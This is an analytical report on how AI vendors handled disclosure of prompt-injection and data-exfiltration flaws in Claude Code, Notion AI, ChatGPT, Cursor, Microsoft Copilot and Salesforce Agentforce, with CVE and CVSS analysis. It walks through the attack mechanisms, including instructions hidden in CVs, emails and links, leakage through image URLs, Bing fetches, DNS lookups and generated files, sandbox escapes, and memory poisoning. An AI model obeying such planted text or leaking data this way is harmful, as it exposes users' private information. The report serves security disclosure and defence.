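Maintainers pin an outside tool, which means naming the exact release that a project's jobs must use, so that a faulty or malicious update cannot enter the project unnoticed. Pinning also keeps out security fixes until somebody changes the version number. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains that without a CVE, automatic scanners do not flag the old version, and without an advisory, a security team has nothing to track.

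A CVE alone would not have been enough for users of the Claude tool. It could have led them to install a version in which Anthropic had blocked one command, but the agent would still have had more access than it needed. Users also needed to know which settings were dangerous and that they should replace any credentials a stranger might have stolen. An advisory can explain this even when no version is completely safe.

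Users cannot stay on an old version of Copilot Agent, because it runs on GitHub's infrastructure. They still had a reason to want an advisory, because issues they had already assigned to Copilot might contain hidden instructions.

Guan raised a similar complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's main coding agent. Its network sandbox is supposed to let the agent connect only to approved sites. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in it. In the first, a setting meant to block all connections allowed all of them. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025 and issued a CVE for a software library inside Claude Code, but not for Claude Code itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a Spanish government database entry, names only the library and gives a severity score of 1.8. A programmer who relied on the setting could easily have missed the CVE or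 thought it unimportant.

The second flaw was that the filter and the operating system read a specially written address differently. The filter approved the address based on its ending, but the operating system read only the beginning and connected to the attacker's site. Guan objected that Anthropic had fixed the flaw without a CVE or any mention in its release notes.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own staff had found the flaw first. It had published the corrected code on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. This explains why Anthropic treated the report as a duplicate, but not why it did not tell users about the flaw. Publishing the fix made a warning more urgent, because attackers could read the code too.

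### A report that Notion had not seen

Someone other than the vendor may reject a report. Notion makes software for shared documents and notes, with an assistant that can edit them. On 24 December 2025, PromptArmor reported a data leak in the assistant through the bug bounty company HackerOne. PromptArmor rewrote the report in the requested format the same day and received the answer "Not Applicable" five days later.

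PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes the attack. A user uploads a job applicant's CV that contains hidden instructions, then asks for help updating a document about candidates. The assistant inserts an image whose web address contains the document's text. Notion asks the user whether to trust the outside site, but by then it has saved the edit and the browser has requested the image. The attacker receives salary expectations and comments on candidates even if the user answers no.

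PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion contacted PromptArmor that day and explained that HackerOne's staff had assessed the report before it reached Notion's team. Notion had a fix running that night. PromptArmor had also found a similar image problem in Notion's email assistant, but its timeline lists a fix only for documents.

Notion's quick response suggests that it would have acted on the original report. HackerOne's staff may have rejected the report because they saw the approval request and assumed it worked, though neither company has explained the decision. Vendors could reduce such mistakes by having their own engineers review any rejected report that claims data theft.

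### OpenAI and ChatGPhish

Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes how text planted on a web page could make ChatGPT add a fake security alert, with a link chosen by the attacker, when a user asked it to summarise the page. The planted text could also make ChatGPT add images, which the browser loaded automatically. Some of these were QR codes, which take users to a website on their phone, where the protections on their computer don't apply.

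When the image loaded, the attacker learned the user's internet address, browser type and when ChatGPT had answered. In the tests Permiso describes, the image did not reveal the conversation, so the leak was much smaller than in Rehberger's image attacks of 2023. The fake alert was more dangerous, because users could reasonably believe it came from OpenAI.

Permiso, a security company, reported the problem on 29 April 2026. OpenAI replied the next day that the report didn't include enough detail to reproduce the problem. The report's title also referred to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs code inside a website, but Permiso's published tests do not demonstrate this. Permiso sent clearer steps on 1 May. This second report was first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an earlier report.

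Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May and published on 29 May. In its account, Permiso mentions no fix and no explanation from OpenAI for the last two labels, which leave it unclear whether OpenAI intended to fix the problem or had already decided to accept it. A vendor that closes a report as a duplicate could at least say whether it is still working on the original.

### Mindgard and Cursor

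Cursor declined to treat one flaw as a security issue, and defended that decision more fully only after the researchers published. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* explains that Cursor on Windows looks for Git, a standard programming tool, in several places, including the project folder the user has opened. A malicious program planted in that folder can therefore run without prompt injection and without the user approving anything.

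Mindgard, an AI security company, first reported this flaw in December 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a resubmitted version was closed within a day as "informative" and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw and confirmed delivery of the report on 20 January. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April and heard nothing. In the same period, Cursor published an advisory for a different Git flaw, reported by the security company Novee, so Cursor's disclosure process was working for some researchers.

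Mindgard released the details on 14 July 2026, calling full disclosure "the nuclear option". Cursor had issued nearly 200 releases since the report without fixing the flaw.

Cursor then responded through the news site Dark Reading. According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Cursor argued that security is a shared responsibility. It said that customers decide which repositories, prompts, MCP servers and tools to bring into their environment, so a flaw that depends on malicious material already being there is generally not Cursor's responsibility. Cursor recommended the Workspace Trust setting for unfamiliar projects and acknowledged that it should have told Mindgard of its decision.

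Mindgard objects that Workspace Trust is off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. It also says Cursor has not shown that the setting blocks this attack. Programmers often open a stranger's project to check whether it is safe.

Mindgard has the better argument here. Cursor could look for Git only in trusted places without affecting its AI features. The makers of several other programming tools have made this change after similar flaws. Cursor's appeal to shared responsibility is more convincing for MCP servers, which customers choose to connect and which may be useful only because they supply outside text.

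The flaw now has a CVE with a severity score of 8.8. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093*, the official record, credits Mindgard and cites an advisory from VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVEs itself. A flaw in installed software can therefore enter the public record despite a vendor's refusal.

### Why CVEs fit some of these flaws badly

A CVE works best for software that people install, because scanners can check which version a company is running. Scanners can't do this for a hosted product such as Notion's assistant or ChatGPT, so a CVE gives customers only a record that a flaw existed, like the one Microsoft issued for EchoLeak.

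The varying behaviour of AI agents also makes their vulnerabilities hard to score and record. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An email that makes an assistant leak data once in 50 attempts can meet this definition, but CVSS has no field for how often an attack works. If a vendor retrains its model and the success rate falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, it is unclear whether the CVE record should list the new model as affected or fixed.

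The third difficulty is deciding who is responsible for a flaw. Guan's attack on the Claude tool depended on Anthropic's prompt, GitHub's automation and the maintainer's settings. A CVE has to identify an affected product, but users can easily miss a warning that names only one component, as the record for Claude Code's sandbox shows.

Vendors and others issue CVEs for flaws in AI agents, so The Next Web goes too far in writing that there is no established framework for disclosing them. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of flaw, also has a category for prompt injection, CWE-1427. It covers products that put outside data into a prompt so that the model cannot tell it from the developer's instructions.

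GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 CVE records in this category. Four, published between August and October 2026, concern GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code; an Amazon toolkit for building agents; the open-source media program MoviePilot; and Context7, which supplies coding agents with documentation.

| Product | Possible result of an attack | CVE assigned by | Affected versions |
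|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Commands run in another user's name | GitLab | Three series, fixed in 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Programs run without the user's consent | Amazon | Before 0.8.5 |
| MoviePilot | Commands run on the host computer | VulnCheck | Up to 3.1.5 |
| Context7 | Stolen credentials and deleted files | VulnCheck | Up to 2.1.2 |

All four products have version numbers, so their CVE records avoid the problem of hosted services. GitLab published a CVE even though one of its own employees found the flaw, whereas Anthropic fixed a flaw silently. Amazon issued no CVE for a serious flaw in its Q Developer agent in 2025, but issued one for the Strands tools a year later.

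The definition of CWE-1427 implies that developers could avoid the flaw by building prompts better, but no known way of building them makes a model reliably separate instructions from data. The records can still describe problems that a developer can fix. Amazon's record, for example, describes a way for an attacker to bypass the request for a user's consent. The company fixed this in version 0.8.5.

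These records sometimes appear too late to help. The flaw in Context7 became public on 5 March 2026, but its CVE record did not appear until 18 August. The nineteen records are also a tiny share of that year's more than 100,000 CVEs. They probably undercount prompt injection, since the Amazon and MoviePilot records also refer to command injection, an older type of flaw, and other authorities may use only the older label.

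### A leaking image and a reworded email

Two findings about Anna's assistant show the strengths of each position. In one, a researcher finds that her chat window loads images from any address, so her bank balance can be sent out as part of an image's web address. In the other, the vendor has trained the model to resist a known hostile email, but a researcher finds a new wording that works.

Private reporting suits the image route, because the vendor can close it for everyone, as Notion did overnight, and an attacker cannot reopen it by rewording the email. Under Bargury's rule, it should also be reported privately, because loading the image is part of the assistant's architecture. Loading it is hard to defend as an accepted design choice, since the assistant can summarise mail without displaying strangers' pictures. After the fix, Anna's firm could learn from an advisory when it was exposed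 and what to look for. If the vendor refuses to act, publication at least lets the firm stop using the assistant for sensitive mail.

The reworded email supports Bargury's argument better. The vendor can train the model on the new text, but that helps Anna little if another wording works next week, and she would learn nothing new from a separate CVE for each wording. The vendor can truthfully call the remaining risk part of the design, but Anna has accepted that risk only if she knows that a stranger's email might make the assistant leak whatever it can read. A permanent public warning would help her more than a series of notices about individual emails.

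Keeping the reworded email private for a short time could still be worthwhile. The vendor might find that the wording exposes a broader gap in its model's training, and tracking each report, as the British agencies propose, would let it repeat the attack on later models. It could also share the text with other vendors whose models might be vulnerable to it. A long delay before publication is harder to justify when no complete repair is coming.

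Real reports usually combine both kinds of finding. PromptArmor separated them in Notion's case. It did not try to defeat the scanner that checks uploaded documents, because it was studying how the data left. Guan's hostile title was only one of many possible wordings, but the agent's access to commands and credentials was an architectural flaw, so under Bargury's rule he would also have reported it privately. Anthropic's main technical change was to block one command, which has the same weakness as blocking one prompt.

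### How much of an attack to publish

Permiso published the text of its attack on ChatGPT without reporting a fix, and Guan's account includes code and screenshots. Researchers have some good reasons to give this much detail, because it lets outsiders check the claim and test whether a fix works, and it makes the finding harder for a vendor to dismiss. OpenAI and GitHub both said at first that they could not reproduce the findings reported to them.

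Those replies are a reason to put full detail in the private report, though not necessarily in the public one. Most readers need to know which products are affected, what an attacker could reach and which settings reduce the risk. The text of a working attack mainly helps people who want to run it, and probably helps them a lot, since Rahman and Kim found it much easier to adapt a working attack than to invent one.

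When an attack relies on rewording an email, a researcher can publish a description of the method and give the exact text to vendors and people who build classifiers. The exact text matters much less for an attack that leaks data through an image once the vendor has closed that route, and publishing it then lets others confirm the fix.

Mindgard could not warn Cursor's users what to look for in an unfamiliar project without also telling attackers what to put in one.

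## Repeat findings and use by criminals in 2026

Private reporting is meant to lead to lasting fixes. Microsoft's Copilot assistants are a good test of whether it does, because researchers keep returning to them. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025. Between June and December 2026, two security companies published three more findings about stealing data through Copilot. Varonis, which sells software for protecting company data, published SearchLeak and CoSnitch. Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security along with the team that found EchoLeak, published ReLeak.

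### SearchLeak and a link to a real Microsoft site

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack through the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, where employees look for company emails, meetings and files. An attacker could send the victim a link to this page with instructions in the part of the web address meant for a search query, and Copilot would follow them as soon as the victim clicked. Filters that look for suspicious websites were unlikely to block the link, because it led to a real Microsoft site.

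EchoLeak's instructions had to get past a classifier that screened outside email. The words in a SearchLeak link reached the model as if the user had typed them, so a defence that screens only outside material would not have checked them.

In the demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and inserted an image whose address contained the title of an email. A title alone can contain a login code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that such codes often stay valid for several minutes, long enough for an attacker to use one.

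Microsoft had two safeguards against this. One turned any formatting code in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The page displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the safeguard took effect.

The other was the Content Security Policy, which blocked images from the attacker's site but allowed them from Bing. Bing lets people search with a picture, and its server fetches the picture from whatever address they supply. The victim's browser contacted Bing, and Bing then requested an address on the attacker's site that contained the stolen title. EchoLeak had used Microsoft Teams in the same way.

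Varonis does not say when it reported the flaw to Microsoft. Microsoft published a CVE on 4 June 2026, saying it had already fixed the flaw, and Varonis published its account on 15 June. Varonis advises security teams to look for approved domains that fetch addresses supplied by users. That is good advice, but only Microsoft can change the list of approved domains that Copilot uses.

### Why SearchLeak has three ratings

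Varonis calls SearchLeak critical. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) also labels it "Critical", but gives it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5, which is high.

The word "critical" and the number come from different scales. "Critical" is the top level of Microsoft's own severity scale, and Varonis was repeating Microsoft's rating. That rating is a little surprising, because the 2024 version of Microsoft's scale for AI flaws put data theft that needs a click one level lower.

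The two CVSS scores differ over a single question, whether the victim has to do anything. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) gives this as Microsoft's reason for the lower score. For a flaw like this one, CVSS adds a number for impact to a number for ease of attack and rounds up to one decimal place:

score = 6.42 × 0.56 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *U*

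The 0.56 represents a serious loss of confidentiality with no other damage. The three factors after 8.22 represent an attack over the internet, low complexity and no need for an account. *U* is 0.62 if the victim has to act and 0.85 if not. These values give 6.43 and 7.48, which round up to 6.5 and 7.5.

Microsoft's answer is the better one, since the attack fails unless somebody clicks. The change history in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a page with the same title on the tracking site CVEfeed, suggests how the NVD reached a different one. It made its assessment on 8 June, a week before Varonis explained the attack, and Microsoft's one-sentence description did not mention a link. (The Next Web writes that the NVD also gave 6.5, but the history records both values.)

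The NVD had also given EchoLeak 7.5, so it rated a theft that needs a click as highly as one that needs none. The disagreement had little practical effect for customers, because they had nothing to install. But a company that ranks its risks by these scores would have placed SearchLeak differently depending on which database it used.

Microsoft filed both the flaw and CoSnitch under command injection, the older category. Anyone who counts prompt injection flaws by CWE-1427, the category specific to prompt injection, would miss both.

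### CoSnitch and a request that ran by itself

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a similar attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. A link could already fill in a request, but the user had to press Enter to send it. Varonis found an undocumented setting that could be added to the link to run the request as soon as the page opened. The request still finished if the victim closed the page immediately.

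The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot. They asked why a link could not run a request by itself, and used each refusal to ask another question. One of Copilot's answers included the setting's name and described the protections that had supposedly disabled it. The researchers tried the setting anyway, and it worked. Varonis calls this "meta-hacking". A model's account of its own software is often wrong, and Copilot's was wrong about the protections, so the discovery depended on testing the setting as much as on questioning Copilot.

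Users can connect Copilot Personal to Gmail, Google Drive and other services. In one test, the link made Copilot find the email address of the latest email's sender, add it to a URL belonging to the researchers, and open that URL with its tool for summarising web pages. In another test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. As with ShadowLeak, the vendor's tool made the request, so a Content Security Policy in the browser would not have stopped it.

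Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, about four months after OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak by forbidding ChatGPT to add anything to an address it had received. Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude by then, but Copilot evidently did not. Such a rule would have blocked the version of CoSnitch that Varonis demonstrated.

Varonis also showed that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory, without a special link, when a user asked it to summarise the page. The instructions stayed until the user deleted them, even if the user changed their password. In one demonstration, Copilot later told the user that a known security flaw posed no risk. Rehberger had found the same memory weakness in ChatGPT in 2024.

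Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026, about eight months after the report. It gave CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) a CVSS score of 8.8. This is higher than SearchLeak's score because Microsoft judged that an attacker could seriously damage the integrity and availability of data as well as its confidentiality. Planted memories explain the integrity rating, but Varonis describes nothing that would explain the availability rating.

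The record lists three people in its credits (one from Varonis, one from Microsoft and one with no stated employer) but not what each of them found. If they worked separately, this supports Project Zero's argument that several parties are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, which makes long periods of secrecy riskier than they used to be.

A general warning during those eight months could have helped users of Copilot Personal, who could have disconnected Gmail. Varonis now recommends connecting as few services as possible, and it could have given that advice earlier without revealing how the link worked. For EchoLeak, Aim knew of no setting that would have stopped the attack.

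### ReLeak's three exits

Cato's team published ReLeak on 3 December 2026. As with EchoLeak, the attacker sends an email, and the victim never has to open it. It takes effect when the victim asks Microsoft 365 Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, matches the three exits to Microsoft's fixes:

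- **An image fetched by Bing.** Copilot put private data in an image address, and Bing's server passed it to the attacker. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November.
- **A file that Copilot created.** Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private data in it. Microsoft's own background processing then opened the link. Microsoft fixed this on 11 November.
- **Copilot's code interpreter.** Copilot can write and run small programs in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network connection. The researchers got around the restriction and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft fixed this on 17 September.

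The second exit is the hardest for a victim to notice. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email") that in tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not anyone opened the file. Restrictions on what the chat window may load do not apply, because no browser is involved.

The third exit contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which, according to Antipov, guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves these sandboxes. Agents that customers build in Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them. The flaw's CVSS score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review.

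Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues had used a similar search against published defences. Cato's search worked against a commercial product, and Microsoft's defences against planted instructions blocked none of the three attacks.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft therefore took four to seven weeks to fix the interpreter and 12 to 16 weeks to fix each of the other two. All three fixes were faster than the one for CoSnitch, but four cases in two products are too few to show that Microsoft is getting faster. Two of the three CVE records were still empty when the researchers published, so customers could not yet read Microsoft's description of flaws it had fixed weeks earlier.

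The researchers concluded that since EchoLeak "too little progress has been made."

### Which repairs lasted

The table compares the four findings. Its last column names a safeguard that researchers had already got past in an earlier attack on Copilot.

| Finding | Entry point | Exit channel | Reported | Fixed | Safeguard that failed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outside email | Image, through Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | None, as the earliest of the four |
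| SearchLeak | Link the victim clicks | Image, through Bing | Date not given by Varonis | By 4 June 2026 | Content Security Policy |
| CoSnitch | Link the victim clicks | Copilot's tool for reading web pages | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | Protection against requests hidden in links |
| ReLeak, images | Outside email | Image, through Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Injection defences and Content Security Policy |
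| ReLeak, files | Outside email | Link in a file Copilot created | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Injection defences |
| ReLeak, code | Outside email | Program run by Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Injection defences |

None of the later attacks used EchoLeak's route through Teams, so the repair to that route may well have held. But the general weakness remained, because attackers needed to find only one approved service that would fetch any address it was given, and Microsoft continued to approve such services.

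The Bing route is the strongest evidence against Microsoft. On 4 June Microsoft declared SearchLeak "fully mitigated", and at most 11 weeks later Cato reported a theft through Bing that did not even need a click. Microsoft may have closed only the link and the gap in how it handled unfinished answers, and left Bing's picture search unchanged. It has not explained what it changed. In 2025 it said it looks for variants of reported flaws, and a search for variants of SearchLeak should have started with Bing.

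Requests hidden in links are a less clear case of a failed repair. Varonis first used one in Reprompt, an earlier attack on Copilot Personal that got past Copilot's protections by making the same request twice. The Next Web reports that Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. Varonis had already reported CoSnitch to Microsoft by then, but Microsoft left the route CoSnitch used open for another seven months.

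The other two ReLeak exits are partly a different problem. Faisal attributes them to Copilot's growing abilities, since an assistant that can write files or run programs has more ways to send data out than one that only answers questions. A more thorough repair of EchoLeak would not have closed those exits, but Microsoft could have tested each new feature as if a stranger's email already controlled Copilot. The broken promise about the sandbox suggests that Microsoft did not test that feature well enough.

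An ordinary email could still start an attack more than a year after EchoLeak became public, so Cato's verdict is fair about the entry point. It is less fair about the individual fixes, some of which seem to have lasted.

### SalesBleed and a second exit from Agentforce

Salesforce's Agentforce had a similar repeat finding. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce introduced Trusted URLs, which was supposed to stop the agent from sending output to unapproved addresses. SalesBleed, published in September 2026, showed that data could still leave through domain-name lookups.

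Rehberger had used the same kind of lookup against Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer. The secret is part of the website name being looked up, so it gets out even if the computer never requests a page, and a control that covers only page requests doesn't stop it.

According to Poireault, Salesforce had closed this route in August, so customers were protected by the time the finding became public. Rehberger published his attacks in August 2025, so Salesforce could have known about this route before it introduced its new control the following month.

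### No known victims of the Copilot flaws

Nobody has reported a theft from a real customer through any of these Copilot flaws. Microsoft lists SearchLeak and CoSnitch as not exploited, Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published ReLeak.

Some reports of criminal use may rest only on a hostile email or web page, which shows that someone attempted an attack. A record of the assistant following the attacker's instructions shows that the injection worked, but only evidence that private data reached the attacker confirms a theft. In the researchers' demonstrations, data did reach the attacker, but the researchers used their own test accounts.

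Automated databases can blur these distinctions. CVEfeed lists one "public exploit" for SearchLeak, in a collection on GitHub. The collection is described there as an archive of technology newsletters in Chinese, and it first appeared the day after Varonis published. It probably just mentions the flaw. A security team that saw only the number of exploits listed could conclude that criminals had a working tool.

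The lack of known victims is reassuring only if someone would have noticed a theft. Varonis argues that CoSnitch's requests looked the same as Copilot opening any other page, and that the change to Copilot's memory left no trace that security software would flag. Varonis sells monitoring, so it has a reason to stress this, but the technical point is sound.

Some traces should remain, however. A SearchLeak link is unusually long and contains instructions, so a company that records the links its employees open can search for such links, as Varonis recommends. Emails used for ReLeak and any files that Copilot created remain until someone deletes them. Microsoft can check more than its customers can, because its own servers delivered the data for SearchLeak and two of the ReLeak exit routes. It has not published how it checked for attacks.

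### What collections of attacks can show

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt and colleagues review 36 studies and incidents involving prompt injection. They argue that these attacks have come to resemble malware, which gets into a system, stays there, spreads and then does its damage. The 2023 attacks they reviewed had at most three stages, while many later ones had more.

The paper gives different figures for the number of multi-stage attacks. The figure is 21 in the abstract, or 58 per cent of the cases, and "at least 15" in the introduction, or at least 42 per cent. Both can be true, but they give quite different impressions of the collection.

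Both figures support the claim that more elaborate attacks are possible than in 2023, but they don't show how common those attacks are. The 36 cases are ones that somebody chose to publish, and an attack that survives a restart or spreads between users is more interesting to present at a conference than one that prints a silly phrase. Criminals may prefer the simplest attack that works. The collection also mixes demonstrations with incidents, so it is not a count of victims.

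Failures hardly ever appear in such collections. Rahman and Kim are an exception. They reported that all 130 attempts with their newly invented web pages failed. Varonis does not say how often its links worked or how many other ideas it tried first. Cato's agents learned from Copilot's refusals, but the published accounts do not give the number of refusals. If a team tries 50 approaches and publishes only the three that succeed, the product appears to fail every time.

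Products that many companies use also attract more researchers. The repeated findings about Copilot show that its defences had gaps, but not that it is less safe than an assistant nobody has examined. Some flaws are missing from the record because the vendor found and fixed them itself or paid for a report under a confidentiality agreement. The record can therefore understate how many flaws there are, even while it overstates how easily attacks succeed.

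Many of the researchers work for companies that sell security products. Varonis ends its account of CoSnitch with an offer to demonstrate its products. Cato sells security for AI agents, as does Adversa, which published a finding about xAI's assistant Grok in August 2026. Commercial interest can influence which flaws a company looks for and how it describes them. For example, Varonis writes that CoSnitch takes data "from enterprises", although the flaw was in the consumer version of Copilot and Microsoft's record lists only the web product.

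Microsoft confirmed SearchLeak and CoSnitch in its own records and patched all three ReLeak flaws, although it had reason to dispute any mistaken report. Its response is good evidence that the attacks worked, but much weaker evidence for a security company's claims about how much data criminals could have taken or how well its own product would have stopped them.
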